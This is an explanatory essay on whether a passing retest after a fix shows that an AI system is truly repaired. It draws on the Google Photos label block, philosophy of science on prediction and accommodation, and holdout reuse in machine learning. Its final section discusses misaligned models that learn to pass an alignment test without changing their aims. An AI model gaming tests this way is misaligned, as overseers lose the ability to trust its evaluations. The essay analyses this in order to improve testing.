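# Does passing a safety test after a fix confirm that an AI system has been repaired?

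## What happens when a failure is fixed and tested again

A safety test puts an AI system through a set of cases and records how often it does something harmful or badly wrong. When a system fails, its developer usually tries to fix it by retraining it, filtering its outputs or altering its code, and then tests it again. The second test very often uses the same cases that exposed the fault. If the system now passes, the developer reports that it has been repaired. It is hard to tell how strongly the pass supports that claim, because the developer designed the fix to produce it. Statisticians and philosophers of science knew this problem long before AI, from cases in which researchers adjusted a theory to fit data they already had.

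A user, a tester or an outside auditor finds a failure, here called the motivating failure because it is the reason for the fix. Engineers look for the cause and change the system. Someone reruns the old cases, the failure does not appear, and the developer announces that the problem is gone. In one of the best-known examples, this process took less than a day.

### Google Photos

In June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a Black programmer, tweeted a screenshot showing that Google Photos had grouped pictures of him and a Black friend under the heading "Gorillas". The app, which Google had released the month before, sorts a user's pictures by what they show. According to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*, the Google executive Yonatan Zunger replied about two hours later and asked to examine the data in Alciné's account. A couple of hours after that, he announced that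 Google was working on a fix.

The Telegraph's *Google Photos labels black people as 'gorillas'* (2015) reports that Google removed the gorilla tag from the app's database after a couple of tweaks to the algorithm failed. Alciné confirmed to Mashable that the label had gone from his app within 15 hours. In the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*, Google's Zunger also promised "longer-term fixes", including better recognition of dark-skinned faces.

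Google had removed the label "gorilla" from the app and had promised to improve how well the software recognized faces. Running Alciné's pictures again could not show whether the software had improved, because without the label the app could not tag any picture "gorilla". It would pass the test even if the software had become worse at telling dark-skinned people from apes.

In 2018, *Wired* tested whether the app could find actual gorillas, using a collection that Gizmodo puts at 40,000 photos. The photographer Đuđić Kalinin recounts in *There, I fixed it* that searches for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" returned nothing, while "baboon", "gibbon", "marmoset" and "orangutan" worked. A Google spokesperson confirmed that the company had blocked "gorilla" in 2015 and the other three words more recently. The block applied to the words, and the software could evidently still recognize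 something in the pictures, since *Wired* could find the missing animals by searching for "zoo" or "jungle". Outsiders also could not easily check the promised work on faces, because searches for "black man" or "black woman" returned people in black-and-white photographs.

*The New York Times* repeated the exercise in May 2023 with 44 images, as reported in PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023). The app found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although some of the photos showed primates. It had been able to find baboons and orangutans five years earlier, so the block apparently covered more animals by 2023. That fits Google's explanation that it had stopped the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

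PetaPixel concludes that Google had fixed nothing, and *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), a paper on hateful content in the large image collections that developers use for training, calls the problem unsolved after eight years. Yet with the block in place, a retest on Alciné's pictures would have passed at any time in those years. A pass would show that the app no longer puts this label on people, which has some value for the people concerned, but not whether the software still confuses them with apes. Gizmodo was right in 2018 that outsiders did not know. "Unsolved" goes slightly beyond the evidence, since the block hides an improvement just as well as it hides the lack of one. That Google kept the block for eight years does suggest that it did not trust the software without it, but a company that could not tolerate even one recurrence would have done the same with a much better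 classifier.

### Three explanations of a pass

The press searches and a re-run of Alciné's photos use different kinds of cases. A repeat test uses the failures that prompted the fix, or any cases that the developer used in making or choosing it. A fresh test uses none of these cases. Re-running the photos in Alciné's account would be a repeat test, even for pictures that the app had labelled correctly, if Google's engineers studied them while looking for the cause. Only Google could run a fresh test of the recognition software, because it would require switching off the word block and using photographs of other dark-skinned people that the engineers had not seen.

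A system may pass after a fix for one of three reasons. First, the fix may have had no effect, and the failure would not have recurred in that test anyway. This is unlikely for an image classifier, which normally gives the same label to the same file. But a chatbot's answers are usually partly random, so one that answers a prompt dangerously once in twenty tries will pass most single retests without a fix. Second, the fix may have changed behaviour only on the tested cases and close copies of them, which is a narrow repair. Third, the fix may have removed the cause of the failure, so that related cases improve too, which is a general repair.

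One example of a narrow fix comes from Google's search engine. In 2012 the scholar Safiya Umoja Noble wrote that the first result for "Black girls" was a pornographic site. Soon after her article, pornographic sites disappeared from the results for that query, but The Markup later reported that Google had not fixed the underlying issue in its algorithms.

Real fixes often fall somewhere between narrow and general. AlgorithmWatch's *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results* describes a case from April 2020, in which the image-labelling service Google Vision Cloud labelled a picture of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer "gun". When the testers laid a salmon-coloured patch over the hand, the label became "monocular". Three days later, on 6 April, the service no longer labelled the original picture "gun". Google said it had found objects mislabelled as firearms across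 a range of skin tones and had adjusted the confidence scores so that the label would appear only when the software was more certain. This change should also suppress false "gun" labels on other objects, but it doesn't address why the colour of the hand mattered, if colour did matter in general. Google denied any systemic bias, and Agathe Balayn, a doctoral researcher at Delft who tried several images, thought the service might be inaccurate without being statistically biased. Retesting one picture cannot show whether the service was biased or only inaccurate.

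Kayser-Bril's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* describes a later test with new pictures of cartoon characters, in which a dark overlay on the skin was in most cases enough for Google Vision to label the character an animal. He infers that Google had yet to address the root cause. The result is fair evidence against a very general repair that would have stopped skin tone from distorting labels of every kind. It has little bearing on whether Google Vision still labels thermometers as guns, because nobody would expect a stricter threshold for firearms to change which characters are labeled animals. Anyone claiming a general repair therefore has to name a cause before it is possible to say which cases count as related, and Kayser-Bril grants that nobody can identify the precise causes here without an independent audit.

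### How far a pass should move opinion

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result supports one hypothesis over a rival. It is the probability of the result if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. By Bayes' rule, the odds between the two hypotheses after the result equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 20 is strong evidence for the first hypothesis over the rival, while a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

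In an invented example, a system has failed a test and its developer has made a fix. An observer with no other information gives each of the three explanations a probability of one third: the fix had no effect, it made a narrow repair, or it made a general one. An unrepaired system would pass the repeat test only 5% of the time, while a system with either kind of repair would pass it 99% of the time. The chances of passing a fresh test are 5% if the fix had no effect, 30% after a narrow repair and 90% after a general one. The system passes the repeat test and then the fresh test.

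| Explanation | At the start | Chance of passing the repeat test | After that pass | Chance of passing the fresh test | After both passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Narrow repair | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| General repair | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

To get the fourth column, multiply each starting probability by the chance of a pass, which gives about 0.017, 0.33 and 0.33, and divide each by their total, 0.677, so that they again add up to one. The last column comes from the same operation on the fourth. (This treats the two results as independent once it is settled which explanation is true.)

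Passing the repeat test raised the probability of general repair from 0.33 to 0.49. All of that gain came from "no effect", because a pass was about 20 times as likely after a general repair (0.99) as after a fix with no effect (0.05). The probability of narrow repair rose by the same amount, since a pass was equally likely after either kind of repair. Running the repeat test again would therefore not help distinguish them, however often the system passed. The fresh test does distinguish them, because a pass is three times as likely after a general repair (0.9) as after a narrow one (0.3). If the system had failed the fresh test after passing the repeat test, the probability of general repair would have dropped to about 0.12 and that of narrow repair would have risen to 0.83.

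A fresh test also provides most of the information that the repeat test does. An observer who saw only a pass on the fresh test would end at 0.04, 0.24 and 0.72, almost the same as the values in the last column.

The figures are made up, and the results depend mostly on two of them. The 5% is the chance that an unrepaired system passes the repeat test. If the failure was intermittent and that chance was really 60%, a single pass leaves the probability of "no effect" at 0.23, and the observer has learned little. Running the same case several times would solve this. The 30% is the chance that a narrowly repaired system passes the new cases. If those cases are nearly copies of the old ones, the chance rises to perhaps 80%, and the ratio falls from 3 to about 1.1. New cases help here only if a narrow repair would probably fail on them.

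Philosophers disagree about whether evidence loses force simply because someone has already used it, but the example doesn't depend on the answer. Reusing the test cases matters here only because training a system on them reliably raises the chance that it passes after a narrow repair, which is 0.99 in the table. In Google's case that chance was 1, because a system without the word is certain to pass whether its recognition is good or bad.

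### What repeat tests are good for

The repeat test is still worth running. It takes little time or effort, and a failure is close to decisive evidence that the fix didn't work. With the invented figures, a failed repeat test raises the probability that the fix had no effect from 0.33 to 0.98. Google seems to have caught failed fixes this way in 2015. The Telegraph called the early tweaks unsuccessful, so somebody must have checked again and found the label still there, and a developer who skipped that check would have shipped one of those tweaks.

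There are also faults for which a narrow repair is enough, or nearly so. If the harm lies in one particular output, blocking that output prevents it, and repeating the test is the right way to check that the block works. Google defends its ape filter with this kind of argument. The filter inconveniences people with photographs of gorillas, however, and a block on words covers only the words on the list. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) reports a user's complaint that searches for "cannabis" and "marijuana" in his own photo library returned nothing, while "hemp" brought the pictures up.

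The most lasting use of a failed test comes when the system changes again. Software engineers keep tests for old failures and run them on each new version, because a change made for one purpose can undo an earlier fix. They call this regression testing, and the case for it is stronger with AI than with ordinary code. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that developers discover what AI systems can do, and how they fail, by testing them after training, so the list of known failures keeps growing. They add that many applications run on a language model that another company maintains and may change without notice. The owner of such an application cannot freeze the version that passed.

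The age of the cases does not matter when the aim is to check that a behaviour that was absent last month is still absent. The old cases are the ones most likely to reveal its return. If a later release of Google Photos had lost the block while the software still made its original mistake, Alciné's pictures would have revealed the problem at once.

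## Does it matter that the evidence was already used?

Philosophers of science say that a theory accommodates evidence if its author designed it to fit that evidence, and predicts the evidence if it fits without having been designed to. Predictivists hold that a successful prediction supports a theory more strongly than an accommodation does, so they would give less weight to a pass on the cases that guided a fix than to a pass on other cases. Opponents reply that the history of a hypothesis does not affect how well the evidence supports it.

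The disagreement grew out of a debate in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries about hypotheses concerning unobservable things. Critics complained that scientists could always adjust such a hypothesis until it fitted the data. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell answered that some of these hypotheses also predicted surprising results. He thought a theory could not do that by chance, so it had to be true. John Stuart Mill replied that fulfilled predictions were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar" and that scientific thinkers should not give them much weight.

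The economist John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that a hypothesis gains no extra support from being proposed before the data are seen. Prediction seems to matter because someone who proposes a hypothesis first usually has another reason to believe it, and that reason and the data together make a stronger case than the data alone. The same applies to repairs. Engineers who know why a system failed and change the part responsible have grounds to expect a general repair before they run any test, while those who made adjustments until the failure went away have only the test result.

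### Old evidence and used evidence

Imre Lakatos, writing in 1970, counted a fact as novel for a theory if nobody knew the fact when the theory was constructed. The problem with this standard is that it makes the strength of a fact's support for a theory depend on when somebody happened to discover the fact.

In 1973, Elie Zahar proposed a different standard, under which a fact that was already known can be a novel success for a theory if it wasn't used to construct the theory. Later writers called this use-novelty. Zahar's example was Mercury, whose closest point to the Sun, the perihelion, shifts slightly with each orbit, by more than Newton's theory could explain. Astronomers had known this for decades when Einstein published general relativity, which accounts for the extra shift. This was not a novel success by the temporal standard, but Zahar counted it as one because, on his account,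 Einstein had not used Mercury's motion to construct the theory.

*Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (Pizzochero and Ratti, 2026) starts from White's 2003 definitions, which follow the same idea. Both accommodation and prediction require that the theory entails the datum and that the datum is true. The theory accommodates the datum if the theorist constructed it specifically to entail that datum, and predicts the datum otherwise.

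The two standards can give opposite answers about a safety test. Suppose a developer fixes a chatbot and then tests it on prompts published two years earlier. If nobody used those prompts in making or choosing the fix, they are use-novel despite their age. Prompts written last week are not use-novel if the engineers tuned the fix on them.

Many philosophers dislike use-novelty because it makes a theory's standing depend on what its author was thinking. Jarrett Leplin objected that a theorist's hopes, knowledge and intentions don't seem relevant to whether the theory is good. It can also be hard to find out what a theorist used, since she may have been guided by a known result without noticing. John Worrall, who helped develop the idea, later removed its dependence on psychology by asking whether the theorist needed the evidence to arrive at the theory, rather than whether she used it.

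One of Worrall's examples is the wave theory of light, which does not specify the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp. A physicist can pass that light through two slits, measure the bright and dark fringes, and calculate the wavelength from them. The fringes support the claim that sodium light is a wave of that length, but only if there is independent evidence that light is a wave. Worrall calls this conditional confirmation. An engineer who tries several strengths of a filter on the failed cases, and keeps the one that stops them all, is in a similar position. Those cases do little to show that a filter is the right remedy, but if it is, they support the chosen strength.

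### Why an unused result might count for more

In 1988, Patrick Maher gave the best-known thought experiment for predictivism, the view that evidence typically confirms a hypothesis more when someone has predicted it. One person watches 99 coin tosses, writes down the apparently random sequence, and predicts heads for the next toss. Another person writes down 100 outcomes before the tossing starts, with heads as the last, and gets the first 99 right. Nearly everyone would trust the second person more about the last toss. A guesser would get 99 tosses right about once in 6 × 10²⁹ attempts, so the second person is much more likely to have a reliable method. The first person's list is no evidence of any method, because it was written after the tosses. Colin Howson and Allan Franklin disputed Maher's analysis, and he defended predictivism in *Howson and Franklin on Prediction* (1993).

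Marc Lange modified Maher's example so that the 99 tosses alternated strictly between tails and heads, and both people expected the alternation to continue. In this version, there is little reason to trust one person more than the other, although one still predicted the tosses and the other still accommodated them. Lange concluded that the difference in Maher's version comes from the sequence. A random-looking list is a set of unrelated claims, so checking 99 of them provides no evidence about the hundredth unless something connects them. The predictor's success on the 99 tosses suggests that there is a connection.

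After a narrow repair, the system behaves well on each case on a list, but for no common reason that extends to the next case. Passing every case on the list supports a claim about further cases only if there is some reason to think that one change produced all the passes.

In his own argument, White compared the theorist to an archer whose aim may or may not be good. Her theory may fit the data because she designed it to fit, or because her way of choosing theories reliably leads her to true ones. The fit is evidence of good aim if she did not design the theory to fit, but not once we know that she did, because the design already explains the fit. An observer can judge a developer's repair methods in the same way, from passes on cases that the engineers did not use.

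Most predictivists now defend only the weak view that prediction matters because it is a sign of something else, such as a reliable method. White called that view uncontroversial and also defended a stronger one. He argued that even scientists who have all the available evidence are unsure how reliable their methods are, so for them a successful prediction is still evidence of that reliability.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, identify a specific danger in accommodation. Data contain errors, and a theorist who fits them too closely fits the errors as well. This is overfitting, and it makes the theory worse at predicting new data. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike showed how to correct for it when comparing families of curves:

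score = log Pr(data | best-fitting curve in the family) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters. A family with two parameters and a log probability of −20 has a score of −22. A family with eight parameters might fit better, at −16, but its score is −24, so the simpler family should predict better.

Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny Predictor proposed her theory after seeing part of the data and predicted the rest, while Annie Accommodator saw all the data before proposing hers. Anyone who can calculate the scores of both theories can ignore this history. For someone who can't, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that Annie's method is defective only when it lacks a safeguard against overfitting. An outside auditor of a repaired AI system usually can't measure how closely the fix follows the particular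 test cases, and so has to rely on knowing which cases the developer used.

### Used evidence that still supports a claim

Some philosophers held that a theory gets no support at all from evidence it was built to fit. Ronald Giere argued in 1984 that such facts "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis". Howson (1990), in *Fitting your theory to the facts*, answered with a counterexample. Suppose someone draws 1,000 tickets from an urn with an unknown proportion of black tickets, replacing each one after drawing it, and 620 are black. She proposes that between 59% and 65% of the tickets in the urn are black. She took this hypothesis from the data, and by ordinary statistical standards the data support it very well. Howson added that Giere had confused an experiment with its result. The result she got cannot refute a hypothesis that fits it, but the experiment could have produced a different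 result.

Howson also followed Keynes in explaining why accommodation often looks weak. Suppose two theories each have a probability of 0.5. The first entails the observed result. The second has an adjustable parameter with ten equally plausible values, only one of which gives that result, so the version with that value starts at 0.05. After the result is observed, the first theory has a probability of 0.91 and the adjusted version has 0.09. This difference comes from the starting probabilities, so the calculation doesn't depend on whether the result was used to construct either theory.

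Deborah Mayo reaches a similar conclusion without using prior probabilities. She holds that a hypothesis has passed a severe test if it would probably have failed that test were it false. In *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts*, Mayo (2008) examines the practice of using data to construct or select a hypothesis that fits them, then citing the same data as support. This practice is sometimes harmless. A teacher who averages a class's SAT scores has built the hypothesis "the mean is x" from those scores. Some hypothesis of that form was certain to fit whatever the scores were, but a false value of x could not have fitted them, so the test is as severe as it could be. Mayo thinks Giere confuses "certain to fit whatever the data are" with "certain to fit whether or not the hypothesis is true".

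In her 1996 book, Mayo uses the 1993 World Trade Center bombing as an example. Investigators found an identification number on a piece of chassis in the wreckage and traced it to the man who had rented the van. They used the number to form the hypothesis that he was the renter, and it was still good evidence for that hypothesis, because it was very unlikely to lead to him if someone else had rented the van.

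The 1919 solar eclipse is a less clear case. One of three sets of measurements appeared to contradict general relativity, and the astronomers rejected it, saying that the Sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Mayo thinks they were right to use those same measurements to show that the instrument was at fault. Robert Hudson replied that there were historical grounds for doubting the mirror explanation, and that a hypothesis made to fit the evidence deserves suspicion from the start. The dispute is relevant to AI testing because a developer can also explain away a failed test by blaming the test.

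Mayo does object to some uses of old data. One study compared many features of infant care, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting, and reported the strong correlations it found. With so many comparisons, some strong correlations were likely to appear by chance. Hitchcock and Sober objected that Mayo applies one definition of severity here and another to the SAT scores. For the scores, she considers whether one particular hypothesis could have fitted them if it were false, while for the study she considers how easily the search would turn up some correlation. Mayo replied that both follow from a single idea of severity.

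The most detailed defence of using data twice concerns climate models. These models represent the effect of aerosols, small particles that on the whole cool the climate, by a number that physics doesn't pin down. Modellers therefore choose the value that best matches past temperatures, which they call calibration. Many climate scientists say that the match then cannot also increase confidence in the model. Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, disagree. The probability of the data on a model with an open parameter is an average over all its settings, each weighted by its plausibility before anyone consulted the data:

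Pr(data | model) = Σ Pr(data | setting) × Pr(setting | model)

In an invented example, two models each have four equally plausible settings. The probabilities of the data are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 under the first model's settings, and 0.4, 0, 0 and 0 under the second's. The average probability is 0.25 for the first model and 0.1 for the second. The same data can be used to choose each model's best setting and to compare the models, and they favour the first model by a ratio of 2.5 even though the two best settings fit equally well.

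Steele and Werndl find this reasoning in a study by Harvey and Kaufmann (2002), which compared models of the warming of the past two and a half centuries. Some models included both natural and human influences and others only human ones, and all the best-performing versions included both. Harvey and Kaufmann also used the same temperature records to halve the range of plausible values for the aerosol effect. Worrall would say that part of the data fixed the aerosol parameter and the rest supported the model. Steele and Werndl reply that all of the data did both, and that splitting the data can lose information.

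They do reject counting the same evidence twice. If a detective suspects a rich visitor because of an earring and some hair at the scene, she can't then cite them as further evidence against the visitor. A developer can easily make this mistake. If the engineers chose a fix because the failures disappeared when they tried it, and the system gives the same answer every time, officially rerunning the same cases adds nothing to what they already knew.

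Steele and Werndl have since qualified the defence. In *Model-Selection Theory*, they call the common intuitions about unused data "too crude", but in *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science* (2016) they accept that some statistical methods support part of them. One such method is cross-validation, in which a statistician fits a model to part of the data, scores it on the rest, and repeats this with different parts.

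### Altering the system instead of the hypothesis

In Howson's urn and in the climate studies, someone looks for a hypothesis that matches evidence they can't change, such as the colours of the drawn tickets or last century's temperatures. A developer repairing an AI system does the reverse, keeping the hypothesis "this system is repaired" and altering the system until the evidence matches it.

A variation on Howson's urn shows the difference. Suppose an urn holds many thousands of tickets and its owner wants to show that they are all black. An inspector draws 20 and finds six white ones. The owner takes the urn and the drawn tickets away to paint the white ones, then brings them back, and the inspector checks the same 20 tickets. All 20 are now black, as they would be whether the owner had painted every white ticket or only those six. If 30% of the tickets in the urn were white and the owner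 painted only those six, 20 new draws would all be black less than once in a thousand times.

A Bayesian can handle this case easily, because the likelihood ratio between "painted everything" and "painted six" is 1 for the old tickets and more than 1,000 for the new ones. Howson can still say that whether evidence was already used is irrelevant in itself, since it matters here only because the paint went on the tickets that the inspector would recheck.

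The usual definitions of novelty have trouble excluding the result of the second inspection. Before that inspection, the owner had already claimed that all the tickets are black. The result was not yet known, so it is novel by Lakatos's standard. The owner also did not use it to construct the hypothesis, so it is use-novel if the definition covers only the construction of hypotheses. To exclude it, the definition of use-novelty needs a second clause that also counts evidence as used if someone relied on the same cases when altering the system.

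Severity needs no such amendment. Mayo (2004), in *An Error-Statistical Philosophy of Evidence*, holds that a result indicates the absence of an error if the test would very probably have detected the error had it existed. The second look at the 20 tickets would certainly have revealed any that were still white, but it had no chance of revealing white tickets elsewhere in the urn. It therefore severely tests the claim that these 20 tickets are now black, but doesn't test whether every ticket is. Similarly, rerunning the failures that motivated a fix is a good test of whether those failures persist but a poor test of whether the system has been repaired more generally. Mayo (2025) repeats her earlier definition of "biasing selection effects", which explicitly covers data, as well as hypotheses, selected or generated in a way that undermines severity.

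Severity is also a better criterion than use-novelty when the cases are unused but the test is weak. Once Google's photo app could no longer use the label "gorilla", it was bound to pass on new photographs of dark-skinned people. If no engineer had seen those photographs, they would have been use-novel, even with the second clause, but they would have had no severity as a test of recognition.

Severity is hard to judge because someone has to estimate how often a narrowly repaired system would pass, and there may be many kinds of narrow repair. Iseda, in *Use-Novelty, Severity, and a Systematic Neglect of Relevant Alternatives*, grants that used evidence can sometimes test a hypothesis severely, but the neglect named in the title is a real danger. A tester who overlooks one way in which the repair could be incomplete will think the test more severe than it is. Steele and Werndl describe the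 same difficulty with what they call the catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the specified models is right. Nobody can say precisely how probable the data are under a hypothesis that nobody has thought of. Use-novelty is much easier to check because it requires only a reliable record of which cases the engineers used. It is therefore a useful place to start, but severity is the better standard.

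### Are unseen cases of the same kind new evidence?

Pizzochero and Ratti apply the philosophers' terms to machine learning in another way, treating the trained model as the theory and the correct answers as the evidence. White had likened theorizing to choosing a theory off a library shelf, and they point out that training is similar because it selects one setting of a network's parameters from all those that its design allows. In their definitions, a correct output is an accommodation if training selected the model to give that output for that input, and a prediction if it did not.

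To see where real outputs fall, they trained a small image-recognition network to find breast cancer metastases in patches of lymph node tissue. Every training patch came from one Dutch hospital, Radboud University Medical Center. They measured performance by the AUC, which is the probability that the network scores a random patch with a metastasis higher than a random patch without one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average AUC over five trained networks was 0.98 on Radboud slides kept out of training and 0.94 on all 34,904 patches from a second hospital, Canisius Wilhelmina, which prepares and stains its slides differently.

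Pizzochero and Ratti argue that a correct answer on an unseen patch is not always fully a prediction, though all these results seem to fit the literal definition of one because the network had seen none of the patches. They argue that training selects a model for the patterns in its data, not for individual inputs. Unseen patches from Radboud contain the same patterns as the training patches, namely the general look of metastases and the look of Radboud's slides. In the ideal case, where the unseen patches are produced in exactly the same way as the training patches, Pizzochero and Ratti call a correct answer "a pure accommodation". Patches from Canisius share only the patterns of metastasis, so a correct answer there is partly a prediction. On this view, whether an output is a prediction is a matter of degree.

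Unseen Radboud patches are better evidence than the training patches, so the claim about them goes too far if it means otherwise. A network that had merely memorized its training patches would get those right but do no better than chance on new slides. An AUC of 0.98 on new slides rules out memorization almost completely, which no score on the training patches could do. Pizzochero and Ratti are right about a different rival explanation, that the network relies on how tumours look under Radboud's stain. Such a network would do just as well on Radboud's unseen slides, so the 0.98 isn't evidence against this explanation, but the 0.94 from Canisius is.

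Pizzochero and Ratti use this argument themselves when they discuss confirmation. If only predictions gave strong support, machine learning models could never be well supported, because almost all their successes are largely accommodations. Pizzochero and Ratti conclude that predictivism doesn't apply to such models. They think a model gains support when it continues to succeed after testers change the kind of input, because that suggests it has found the patterns that matter. This is close to Mayo's position that a test on changed inputs is informative because a model that relied on the wrong patterns would probably fail it.

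They also propose a prediction score, which measures how far an output is from pure accommodation. The network turns each image into a list of 512 numbers, scaled to form a vector of length one. The score is the average distance from a new image's vector to those of its k nearest training images, divided by √2, the largest possible distance. It runs from 0, for an image that the network treats as identical to training images, to 1, for one that has nothing in common with them. One of the trained networks succeeded mostly on images that it represented as similar to training images. With k set to 10, the median score was 0.11 for Canisius patches that it classified correctly and 0.19 for those it got wrong. The network was also less confident about correct answers with higher scores.

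The score is less useful for judging how much a success proves. For correct answers on unseen Radboud patches, the median score rose from 0.10 at k = 1 to 0.18 at k = 1,000, while for Canisius it rose from 0.10 to 0.19. Pizzochero and Ratti see this as further evidence that the Canisius results are mostly accommodation. But a network that had learned to ignore the stain would place patches from both hospitals close together, and its scores would be low because it generalized well. The score measures what the network treats as similar, which can differ from what the inputs have in common. The Canisius test is more informative because the hospitals are known to prepare their slides differently, but the score barely reflects that difference.

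A second experiment shows that the date of a test case may matter little. ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences from 2021 or earlier, filled in hidden parts of 300 proteins that entered a database in 2026. At k = 10, the median score for its correct answers was 0.17, still near the accommodation end. According to the paper, most new entries are related to old ones. New test prompts for a chatbot may resemble old ones in the same way. Steele and Werndl argue that holding back some past climate data for a separate test doesn't help if the future climate differs enough from the past.

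Pizzochero and Ratti consider whether their argument would also make Einstein's predictions accommodations, since the data available to him already reflected the structure of gravity. They think it would not, because he also relied on general principles that did not come from those data, and part of his theory's prediction about starlight follows from those principles. A trained network has few comparable principles and depends almost entirely on its training data. Fixes differ in a similar way. A programmer who corrects a faulty line of code can work out from the code which other inputs the correction will affect. A developer who retrains a network on its failures has mostly those failures as evidence, and can find out how far the change extends only by testing.

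## Training on a test, selecting by it and running it again

When a model fails a test, its developer can discard it and train a new one, or train the same model until it passes. In March 2025 the AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott gave a short numerical example in which a pass is much stronger evidence of alignment after the first method than after the second. An aligned model has the aims its developers intended.

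### Discarding failures or training them away

In MacDermott's example, a developer has a list of ideas for training a model, and one idea in ten yields an aligned model. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The developer picks an idea at random, trains a model and tests it only after training. If the model fails, the developer discards it and trains a new one using another idea.

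Out of 100 such models, 10 are aligned, and 9 of those pass. The other 90 are misaligned, and 9 of those pass too. So half of the 18 that pass are aligned, compared with a tenth of all the models. Each attempt has an 18% chance of passing, so the developer needs about 5.6 attempts (1/0.18) on average to get a model that passes.

Suppose the developer makes the test part of training and penalizes the model whenever it fails. MacDermott assumes that a tiny change to a misaligned model is enough to make it pass without changing its aims. Training would then probably find that change. Nearly every misaligned model would pass, and about 10% of the passing models would be aligned, the same proportion as with no test.

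The 50% follows mathematically from the assumptions. The 10% is MacDermott's judgement, and he grants that nobody can be sure how the penalty would affect training. He compares the two methods to looking for a French speaker by asking for a translation of one sentence. If you stop strangers in the street, the first one who can translate it probably speaks French, but if you put up a poster offering a million pounds for the translation, the first person to read it will look up the answer.

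The result of the example depends heavily on its numbers. If only 1% of ideas work, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, then about 2% of the models that pass are aligned. MacDermott accepts this. He was arguing against the view that a developer who detects misalignment must either stop or train against the detector, and selection can be the better option even if it isn't good enough.

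A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects that the attempts would not be independent. The same community, and often the same people, come up with all the ideas, so each failure is a reason to expect less of the rest. For example, suppose it is equally likely that 20% of the ideas work and that none do, which still averages 10%. A developer who keeps trying will eventually get a pass in either case. In the first case 69% of passing models are aligned and in the second none are, so the developer has about a 35% chance of ending up with an aligned model, rather than the 50% chance if the attempts were independent.

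The reply also argues that training on a test is sometimes better than selecting by it. Training on the test usually lowers the likelihood ratio of a pass, but it may also raise the prior odds that the model is aligned. If it made every model pass and also raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the developer would do better than by selection. A pass would then be worthless as evidence, so any confidence in the result would have to come from knowing what the training does.

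Real developers also use earlier results to decide which ideas to try next. MacDermott admits that this can overfit, though he thinks it is much less of a problem in practice than training on the test. The reply recommends learning from failures, since a developer who drops bad ideas will do better than one who keeps choosing from the whole list. But a search guided by the test favours whatever passes, including any idea that tends to produce misaligned models that are good at passing.

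Ordinary fixing falls between blind selection and training directly on the test. Engineers read the failed answers, identify a likely cause, revise the model and test it again. Because they know what the test contains, they can easily make a change that helps the model pass and does nothing else. They may also understand the failure and remove its cause, whereas blind selection involves no attempt to do so.

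MacDermott's numbers extend to this case. Suppose engineers patch every model that fails until it passes, and a patch never harms an aligned model. Of 100 models, 10 are aligned from the start, 9 are misaligned but pass anyway, and 81 are misaligned and need a patch. If every patch is a narrow repair, 10 of the 100 end up aligned. If half of the patches are general repairs, which remove the cause, about 50 do. Patching therefore gives the same share of aligned models as discarding the failures only when roughly half of the patches are general repairs. The engineers can't learn from the final test whether they have reached that level, since all 100 models pass it.

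### How a held-out test wears out

The usual protection in machine learning is a held-out test, whose cases the developer keeps out of training. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, recommends keeping these cases in a "vault" until the end of the work. If a developer tests many versions on them and keeps the one with the fewest errors, that version will look better than it is, because part of its success is luck on those particular cases.

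Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how large this effect can be. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no method could truly predict the labels more than 50% of the time. They selected attributes that correlated with the label in the training cases and kept those that correlated in the same direction in the held-out cases. They then built a classifier from 500 of these attributes, giving each an equal vote based only on the direction of its correlation. The classifier scored over 63% on the held-out cases and about 50% on new ones.

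She never trained on the held-out cases and used them only to reject attributes. But about 500 of the 10,000 attributes pass both checks by luck, and each of these favours the right answer in the held-out cases by about 0.015 of a standard deviation. That is too little to matter for one attribute, but across all 500 it adds up to about 7.6 standard deviations, against a random scatter of about 22 in the total, so the vote is right 63% of the time.

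Dwork and colleagues proposed Thresholdout, which puts a program between the analyst and the held-out cases. If a result on the training cases roughly agrees with the held-out result, the program only confirms the agreement. If the two disagree, it returns the held-out result with random noise added, and it allows only a limited number of such disagreements. With Thresholdout, the analyst in the same experiment no longer overfitted to the held-out cases.

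They also proved a bound that helps compare ways of using a test. If everything a developer has learned from the test would fit into k bits, where one bit is a single yes or no, the chance that the test misleads is at most 2^k times what it would be for an unused test. If that chance started at one in a million, ten pass-or-fail results could raise it to about one in a thousand at most. An engineer who reads even one page of failed answers receives thousands of bits, which is too many for the bound to guarantee anything.

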